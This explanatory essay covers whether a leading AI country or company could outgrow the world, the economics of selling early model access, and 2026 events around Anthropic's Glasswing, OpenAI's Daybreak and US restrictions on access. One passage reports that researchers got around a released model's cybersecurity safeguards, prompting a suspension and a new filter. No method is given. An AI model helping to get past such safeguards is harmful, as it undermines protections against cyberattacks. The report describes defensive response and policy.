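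Davidson finds that the hardest objection to answer is that followers can copy technology the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century by adopting methods that already existed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose as the model used more computing power on a question. Customers who rent a model can train their own on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

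The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AI that can do mental work still needs factories, materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers to build advanced robots with German machines. German manufacturers might keep most of the gains if several American developers competed for the business, but a single developer could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself. In either case, the robots and the factories that make the next generation of robots would be in Germany.

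How much a follower gains from copying depends on how quickly it can copy relative to how quickly economies grow. Suppose a follower always takes two years to reproduce the leader's technology. If economies double every 30 years, the follower's output is about 5% below the leader's, but if they double every year, it is only a quarter of the leader's. AI might also make copying faster, but only for followers that have good AI of their own or can buy it. A developer that kept its best model to itself would therefore also make its other inventions harder to copy.

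Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid profitable sales by its own companies and accept lower income in the short run. He thinks a democracy would find this hard to justify, especially if it meant excluding other democracies. He considers an attempt more likely from a small faction that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or from a US-led alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states and built on existing controls on chip exports. He is unsure whether copying would keep such a leader below 90% of world output.

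### Resources in space

Copying would matter less if the leader could take resources that followers could not later share. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. In the most speculative part of his argument, Davidson says that a country able to collect the rest could raise its output enormously if it did not run out of materials.

Davidson describes two ways space could matter. A country that had temporarily reached 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources. Those resources would make its lead permanent even after everyone had the same technology, whereas without them other countries would eventually catch up after it reached the limits of technology. Alternatively, a country with 60% of output might get almost everything by arriving first. Davidson doesn't know whether arriving first would bring such a large advantage. Other countries would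 also have strong reasons to resist if they saw this coming.

The United States already has a large lead in reaching space. In a November 2026 episode described in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. An early arrival could occupy scarce orbits, gain experience sooner and start building with materials already in space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking its spacecraft or striking its launch sites. Controlling launches would also fall far short of controlling the Sun's energy, because no country has yet built a self-sustaining industry in space.

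### One company against everyone else

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating its own research before its rivals did, using that lead to buy up most of the computing power, and staying ahead through lobbying or even sabotage of competitors. AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's useful intellectual labour.

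A company with a lead in AI would still lack factories, machines and power stations. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion, about four times annual world output. No company could buy more than a small part of this, so it would have to build machines that made more machines. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's productive capital.

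When he wrote the essay, Davidson bet against this, mainly because he expected physical capital to double about once a year after the arrival of AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if everyone else stopped building. Binder gets a similar doubling time from the industry tables. *The industrial explosion* also estimates a doubling time on the order of a year for robots made with current physical technology, while the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

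The company's government would also have strong security reasons to stop it from acquiring industrial power on this scale. Suppliers with no close rivals, such as ASML, could demand a large share of the gains in return for their help. But a company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up.

Davidson later revised his estimate upwards. He now thinks the nine months should start after a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software, rather than when AGI first arrives. The company would then have much more capable AI to design self-reproducing machines, so a very short doubling time is more plausible. The scenario still depends on machines that nobody has built and a monopoly that rivals and governments fail to break.

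### The RAND model

Davidson's rule makes bigger economies grow faster by assumption. Sytsma asks which conditions would widen a gap between two economies. His model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, and tracks three gaps between them: technology quality (T), how widely they use AI (D), and hardware such as chips and data centres (H). He measures the gaps as natural logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead.

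In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in T = φ + λ₁T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

Change in D = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × (the excess of D over H, if any)

Change in H = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a set period and then fades. Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative value means imitation and catch-up investment close the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. A leader that uses AI more widely learns from the experience (β), better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware limits the use of AI (τ).

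The gap in income per person, Y, equals αK + (1 − α)(T + D), where K is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, K rises to match T + D, so Y also equals T + D. When hardware is the limit, H replaces D. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it can't stop the technology gap from widening when hardware is plentiful.

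An intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, makes λ₁ positive. The technology gap then widens even without a contribution from the other two. This happens only if the leader gains more from its AI than the follower gains from its own AI and from copying, so useful AI researchers alone are not enough.

The gaps can also widen when imitation acts to narrow each of them. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.3, hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended. If T and D are both 0.5, imitation reduces each by 0.1 a year. But the leader's wider use of AI adds 0.15 to its technology lead, and its better technology adds 0.15 to its lead in use, so both gaps grow. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If β and ρ were only 0.1, the loop would add just 0.05 to each gap and both would shrink. When λ₁ and λ₂ are negative,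 the flywheel outweighs imitation if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. In the first case, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

A hardware shortage limits how quickly the leader can put its technology to use, but it may not protect the follower, because a richer leader can also afford more chips and data centres. These let it use more AI, learn more, earn more and then buy still more hardware. If investment is fast and the hardware gap would otherwise close, this reinvestment loop widens the gaps when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With β at 0.9, μ at 0.1 and both λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2, βμ is 0.09 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.02, so the leader pulls away even though copying steadily erodes its technology and hardware leads.

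### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment, with 500 runs for each combination. A run "converges" if the gaps eventually close. He also counted runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

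| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, below 100-fold | 100-fold gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
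| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The share of runs that converge barely changes with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly widens the gap at year 20 in runs that would have diverged anyway. In the middle group of diverging runs, the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower by year 20, a smaller gap than the group's label suggests.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82, 80 got there through hardware reinvestment and two through the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely worked alone because the leader's growing use of AI usually ran into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment took over. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, although some runs took only three,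 and about 14.5 years without one.

These results show that an intelligence explosion is unnecessary in principle, but not that a hundredfold gap has a 50% chance of happening, because the share of runs that produce one depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value makes the gaps diverge, so that range alone ensured that about 62.5% of the runs would diverge.

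The top of the range rests on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles its efficiency every six months. He then assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting lead. Multiplying these together gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. He had no historical evidence for β and ρ, so he let each vary from 0 to 1.

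A reader with different beliefs can roughly reweight the results. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did, or between 5% and 6%. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had a 10% chance, but accepted the model's other assumptions, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of 51%. But those assumptions have equally little basis. For example, the draws treat the terms as unrelated, although a country that is good at copying technology may also be good at using it.

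Sytsma also holds each λ constant however large the gap becomes, though copying may become more rewarding as the leader pulls further ahead. He notes that if it did, fewer cases would diverge, and in those the gap would generally settle at a very large but finite size. The model also gives the two blocs no allies and leaves out trade in goods, which was Davidson's first difficulty.

Even if Sytsma's forecast for countries is correct, we can infer little from it about their companies. He assumes competitive markets within each bloc, so the leading bloc could become 100 times richer while its AI developers earned only modest profits. The gains would then go to the developers' customers and suppliers, as in the competitive markets described earlier. A country's permanent lead makes its top developer rich only if other developers in the same country cannot catch up either.

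### How much a follower could do

Sytsma tested two responses by the follower, each starting when the leader became five times richer. In *full-stack denial*, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion, for example by restricting advanced computing and supply chains. In *ecosystem containment*, the follower uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented by year 20.

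| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better without an intelligence explosion because it weakens the links the leader's growth depends on. With an intelligence explosion, the technology gap keeps widening even if the leader has trouble using its AI or buying hardware. In runs where strong denial then failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Starting strong denial earlier raised its success rate to about 25%.

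Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this better for intelligence explosions than for the slower routes. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well at somewhat larger gaps as at small ones, and moving from weak to strong denial at the same starting point tripled the success rate. These success rates come from only about 80 runs.

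The simulation assumes that the policies work as intended. In the medium version of denial, for example, the follower cuts the leader's learning from use and its reinvestment in hardware by a fifth each. The simulation calculates the effects of such cuts, but it provides no evidence that a country five times poorer than its rival could impose them.

### If AI cannot replace every worker

Both arguments depend on AI being able to stand in for human labour. Sytsma's main model treats the two as perfect substitutes, so a country can always get more done by adding more AI. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption with a standard formula for combining two kinds of labour:

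Effective labour = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε)

Human labour is fixed at 1, A is the amount of AI labour, and ε measures how easily one replaces the other, with a value of 1 for perfect substitutes. If AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do, a 1% increase in AI labour raises effective labour by 0.9% when ε is 1, and by 0.75% when ε is 0.5, where substitution is easy but imperfect. Imperfect substitution therefore weakens the loops that run through the use of AI, but they can still operate, and they regain strength as AI takes over more of the work. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution need not prevent a decisive advantage.

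His conclusion covers only cases in which ε is above zero. When ε is below zero, neither human nor AI labour can make up for a shortage of the other. If ε is −1, the same 1% increase in AI raises effective labour by only 0.1%, and the benefit keeps shrinking as AI increases because human labour has become the bottleneck. The flywheel and the reinvestment loop would both weaken then, and a follower would have time to catch up.

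Binder replies that if AI could do 19 tasks out of 20, the workers it displaced could all move to the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the last task by then. But if production doubled every year, AI would have little more than four years to learn it, and accountants and lorry drivers would all have to be able to retrain for whatever work remained. If AI still couldn't do the last task and human workers became no more productive at it, a leader that started level with its rival could get at most about 20 times ahead, well short of Sytsma's hundredfold gap.

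## What early access is worth

A developer with a lead in AI can give some firms access and withhold it from others, whether the lead lasts months or decades. Because a trained model costs little to copy, every firm in an industry could use it at once. But a firm gains most from the AI when its rivals lack it, so each additional user makes access worth less to the others. Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s for patents on cost-cutting inventions.

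### Four rivals bid for access

Suppose four identical firms sell the same product and compete as in Cournot's model, each choosing how much to produce. Customers will buy Q million units a year at a price of a − Q dollars. Each unit costs c dollars to make, and a − c is 20. An AI would cut the cost by $5 a unit. If K firms have the AI, each produces 9 − K million units a year and each of the others produces 4 − K million. A firm's margin per unit in dollars equals its output in millions, so its profit in millions of dollars is the square of that number. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

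| Firms with the AI | Profit of each firm with it | Profit of each firm without it | Most a firm would pay | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16 | – | – |
| 1 | 64 | 9 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 49 | 4 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 105 |
| 4 | 25 | – | 24 | 96 |

The most a firm would pay depends on what it would earn without a licence. When the developer auctions a single licence, a firm that loses the auction earns $9 million rather than its previous $16 million, because a rival gets the AI. Each firm will therefore bid up to $55 million. The same reasoning gives $45 million with two licences and $35 million with three. With four licences, no other firm can take the place of one that refuses, so a firm that refused would face three rivals with the AI and earn $1 million. It will therefore pay at most $24 million. *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* (Sen and Tauman, 2018)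 gives these rules for any number of firms.

The developer earns the most by selling three licences and leaving one firm out. A fourth licence would bring in $24 million but reduce what each of the other three firms pays by $11 million. It would also lower the price of the product by another dollar, which would benefit customers by $19.5 million a year. The combined gains of customers, firms and developer would rise by $10.5 million. This fits a general result in *How to License Intangible Property* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) that the seller of an invention typically has too little incentive to spread it.

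Katz and Shapiro also found that such a seller earns more by auctioning a fixed number of licences than by posting a price. At a posted price, a firm considering becoming the third buyer would compare the $36 million it would earn with the AI to the $4 million it would earn if only two rivals had it, so it would pay up to $32 million. In an auction of exactly three licences, it would pay up to $35 million, because a rival would take any licence it turned down. The best posted price raises $96 million, compared with $105 million from the auction.

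### Paying to avoid exclusion

All four firms end up worse off than before the AI existed. Three of them each pay the developer $35 million out of a $36 million profit and keep $1 million, and the excluded firm also earns $1 million. Their combined income falls from $64 million to $4 million. Of the developer's $105 million, $45 million is extra profit that the AI created and $60 million is profit that the firms used to keep.

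If all four firms agreed not to buy, each would continue to earn $16 million. But the agreement would be hard to maintain, because any one of them could raise its profit to $64 million by breaking it. The firms would do better if the developer could not make them pay their full bids. With three licences, a buyer that pays less than $20 million ends up with more than its original $16 million, but the fourth firm loses $15 million whatever its rivals pay.

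### How a better AI changes the number of buyers

The developer's choice depends on how much the AI saves. The next table repeats the calculation for four sizes of saving and gives the developer's revenue in millions of dollars a year.

| Saving per unit | One licence | Two licences | Three licences | Four licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.6 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| $5 | 55 | 90 | 105 | 96 |
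| $10 | 140 | 200 | 169 | 144 |
| $20 | 400 | 356 | 300 | 256 |

A developer sells a slightly useful AI to everybody but an extremely useful one to a single firm. With a saving of $20, that firm could charge the full monopoly price and still drive its rivals out, because that price would be no higher than their costs. Economists call such an invention drastic. Kamien and Tauman (1986) found in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* that only a drastic invention goes to a single producer.

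A developer that also made the product would keep a drastic saving to itself, because it would earn $400 million alone, while it and one licensed rival would earn only $356 million combined. Katz and Shapiro's *On the Licensing of Innovations* (1985) found a similar pattern for two competing producers, who tend to license minor inventions to each other if they are equally efficient but do not license major ones.

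AI developers compete with some of their customers. For example, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes with products that other companies build on Anthropic's models. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) models a developer that withholds its best AI from such rivals. The developer gains more when the withheld AI is further ahead of the public one, and when the developer excludes a larger share of customers. Besanson argues that this gain lasts as long as the developer withholds the better AI, even if the public models compete with each other. But his model has only one developer. If there were several, another could end the advantage by releasing an equally capable AI.

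Competition between developers also makes exclusion less profitable. In *Licensing the Market for Technology*, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) found that competition leads owners of technology to license more widely, sometimes more widely than is efficient. Suppose a free open-weight model gave all four firms $4 of the $5 saving. The developer could then charge only for the last dollar. It would do best by selling to all four firms, and its revenue would fall from $105 million to about $29 million. After paying the developer, each firm would keep about $17.6 million, slightly more than it earned before either AI existed.

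The firms in the example also sell identical products, so competition between them lowers their profits more than usual. Rey and Salant (2012) point out that when products differ, each new licence adds variety that customers value, but still intensifies competition and reduces profits.

The calculations so far assume that the developer charges an upfront fee. If it instead charged all four firms $5 a unit, it would take the whole saving, like the developer that charged $30 a unit in the first example. Each firm would still earn $16 million, and the developer would collect $80 million. Sen and Tauman show that charging by the unit always spreads an invention to every firm but keeps prices higher than upfront fees do. In an industry with many firms, it is usually also more profitable for the seller.

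### Access as a gift

A developer that wants loyalty more than revenue can give access away. It does the most for a supporter by giving access to that supporter alone. A sole recipient's annual profit is $48 million higher than before the AI. The gain falls to $33 million each with two recipients, $20 million each with three and $9 million each with four.

Favouring one firm also creates opponents, because each of the other three loses $7 million. A developer that wants many supporters could choose one firm in each of many industries. Giving a bank early access does not make access less valuable to an airline, so each favoured firm could gain as much as if it were the only recipient. However, the developer would also create opponents in each industry.

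The recipient would lose more if the developer moved the licence to a rival than it gained by getting the licence. Its profit would fall by $55 million, from $64 million to $9 million. The threat of losing access may therefore keep a supporter loyal long after any gratitude has faded.

### How long the advantage lasts

Early access gives a firm this kind of advantage only until others catch up. Suppose one of the four firms gets the AI three months before the rest. During those months it earns at a rate of $64 million a year, compared with $9 million if a rival had been chosen. The difference over three months is about $14 million. After the release, all four earn $25 million a year. If every firm needs two months to install the AI, the first firm still keeps its full three-month lead.

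The promised period of early access is the longest a head start can last. If another developer releases an equally good AI after three months, a year of early access is worth no more than three months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that public rankings of models change every few weeks and that open-weight models remain close to the best closed ones. Early access to a particular model can therefore lose its value quickly.

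But permanent early access to new models is worth more when progress is rapid, because a firm gains more from always being a few months ahead. In the example, a firm that alone has a $1 saving earns $8.6 million a year more than it would if a rival had the saving instead. With a $5 saving, the difference is $55 million a year. A supporter should therefore care more about a promise of early access to all future models than about a long period of exclusive use of the current one.

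Some gains continue after the head start ends. The favoured firm's share of sales rises from 25% to 47% while it alone has the AI, and some of its new customers may stay out of habit. If they add $5 million a year to its profit for four years, the firm gains another $20 million, more than it gained during the three months of early access. Patents can also turn a short lead into a much longer one. A drug company that finds a promising compound during a month of early access can apply for a patent that lasts up to twenty years, and a rival that finds the same compound a month later can't patent it.

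Traders can also profit from a short lead, since they need only buy or sell before prices change. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 releases of frontier models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the days around a release, shares that usually move with AI news outperformed, on average, those that do not. Someone who knew in advance that a model was unusually good might have earned more than this average. However, the study does not measure any trader's profits, and insider-trading law may forbid such trades. Even public information can take time to affect prices, and the study puts the American market's recognition of DeepSeek's R1 model a week after its release.

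### Recipients that do not compete

In defensive cybersecurity, one organisation can benefit from an AI without making it less useful to others. Suppose four hospitals could each avoid $10 million a year in losses from cyberattacks by using an AI to find flaws in their software. Each would pay up to $10 million a year however many others had it, so the developer would earn the most by selling to all four. The developer could also give access to supporters as a reward, and each of four supporters would gain as much as a single one would. If the hospitals used the same software, each repair would also protect the others.

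The most direct evidence of what early access does for recipients comes from cybersecurity. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied 13 large organisations, nearly all American companies, that received Anthropic's Mythos model early to look for software flaws. It compared their disclosures of flaws with those of 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Over about six months, disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose even more, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

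Compared with 26 other large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Mosk ended that comparison in May 2026 because some of those firms may have received the model in June. The shorter period may explain much of the difference, since the increase relative to Chinese firms was also only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from the AI. The average firm's own staff found about 32 flaws a month after getting access, up from about four, but these account for only a third to two fifths of the total rise. Reports from outside the firms roughly tripled, although independent researchers did not have the model. But disclosures may greatly understate what the recipients found. Anthropic reported that the recipients had discovered more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while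 Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations.

Outsiders appear to have gained from the recipients' early access, unlike the fourth firm in the licensing example. Independent researchers who had previously worked only on the recipients' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other firms outside China. Some of the decline may continue an earlier trend. But if attackers respond to better defences by choosing easier targets, protecting some organisations could still harm the rest, as exclusion harmed the fourth firm.

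Early access has not yet been proven to prevent attacks. The recipients disclosed more flaws, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month, so the exploited share fell only because the total grew. Most of the extra flaws were not yet being exploited, and repairing them might prevent attacks later.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the relevant competition, between defenders and attackers, as a race that proceeds week by week. A defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The paper estimates each side's weekly chance of completing each step with different AI models. The table shows the average times these estimates imply for a single flaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model and Mythos as the newer one.

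| Who has the newer model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks when both sides get the better model, but the defender finishes first if only the defender has it.

In the main case, which has two flaws, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. This number is only illustrative. It falls to about 12 weeks with a single flaw, and it depends on how much delay harms the developer. Landolt and colleagues chose that level of harm from a range in which a temporary head start beats both immediate release and permanent secrecy. They took the weekly chances from five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model.

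Defenders also have to finish before attackers find another way to get similar AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a state agency or criminal group might steal the model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. If attackers managed this after six weeks, a promised 24-week head start would last only six weeks, and on these estimates the average patch would not ship for another month. Users would then have to install it, which Landolt and colleagues assume takes up to nine more weeks.

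## Who received the strongest models first in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. From June, the US government also helped decide who got new models early, under rules it had still not published by November.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

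Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

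Anthropic's stated reason was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have models as good. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it.

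Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so shared it equally. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. OpenAI later charged $5 and $30 for its own strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Glasswing could therefore turn recipients into well-paying customers. But Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which are unlikely to become large buyers.

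On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by the number of people an attack could affect favours large organisations for security reasons, though Anthropic made the estimates itself.

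OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. The company had earlier said it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as CyberScoop reported, and that it wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify. But OpenAI still chooses its partners. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, companies that want to be partners fill in a form, and OpenAI's staff contact those whose work they think is a good fit.

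In August OpenAI admitted more partners to Daybreak, including Accenture, IBM, Cloudflare, Sophos, CrowdStrike and Cisco. CrowdStrike and Cisco had also been among the first in Glasswing. Some members got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse risky tasks (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). Partners can use OpenAI's models to protect their own customers, so a small firm can benefit from Daybreak without joining it. But it has to buy that protection from a company OpenAI has admitted, which gives those companies an advantage over other security firms.

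### The June restrictions

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, the same day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary system for early access. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before any "trusted partners" received it, and could work with the government to select those partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

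Ten days later, on the evening of June 12, the government used a binding power instead. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both versions of a model it had released on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that blocked much cybersecurity work, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

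The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the one attack the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also trained a new filter that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked harmless requests more often.

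At the government's request, but not under an order, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had "shared" their participation with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

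The table shows who outside the two companies could use the new models at each stage.

| From | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A few Glasswing partners | US government, for previews |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | US government, for previews |
| June 26 | Nobody | Some US organisations | About 20 companies |
| July 1 | The public | Some US organisations | About 20 companies, with more expected |

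If Axios is right about GPT-5.6, only government-approved customers had either company's newest models between June 26 and June 30. This probably gave them little commercial advantage, since older models stayed on sale and the wait was short. In the earlier licensing example, a firm would gain less than $2 million from the 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and its clearance, even if no other firm in its industry had the AI.

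### Gold Eagle and the trusted partner list

In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, and official and anonymous accounts of it differ. The White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies report software flaws, coordinate their scanning and decide what to repair first. The announcement does not mention approving access to models. This matches the June order, which dealt with the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in separate sections.

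CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, published on July 17, cited two unnamed people who said that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the latest models. CNBC also reported, from one unnamed person, that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government consent for each partner. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Quartz (2026) and other outlets attributed the story to CNBC, so their articles do not confirm it independently.

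Anthropic's account supports part of what CNBC's sources said. The company said publicly that it restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this on June 26, and that it was still working with officials to readmit its other partners. The government had therefore influenced who received a model at least once. It is less certain that the government has approved every partner since July, because that claim comes from anonymous sources and both companies continued to expand their own programmes.

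The government finished its voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A few days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that some open models would be exempt from review. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the rules.

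Without published rules, companies that wanted to become trusted partners couldn't tell what would qualify them or whether they could appeal against a refusal. The Information described confusion over the programme in September. OpenAI had asked for a "repeatable process" for future releases, and Anthropic had asked for a durable and transparent one that would give defenders certainty about their access.

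The rules were still secret in November, when The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose them. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a separate accord with it. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines concern safety monitoring and internal controls, not who gets early access.

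Anthropic had meanwhile made its own rules somewhat more open. On October 6 it introduced three levels of access that qualifying security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. All three levels cover new models as well as current ones, so members have some assurance about future access.

### The case for staged access and the case against secret rules

Staged access gives defenders time to patch their software before attackers get similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply a similar time, ten weeks, for an average patch made with the newer model.

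Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The members' repairs also protect other users of the same software. But Anthropic found that the main bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Members that cannot patch flaws as fast as the model finds them will lose part of their head start.

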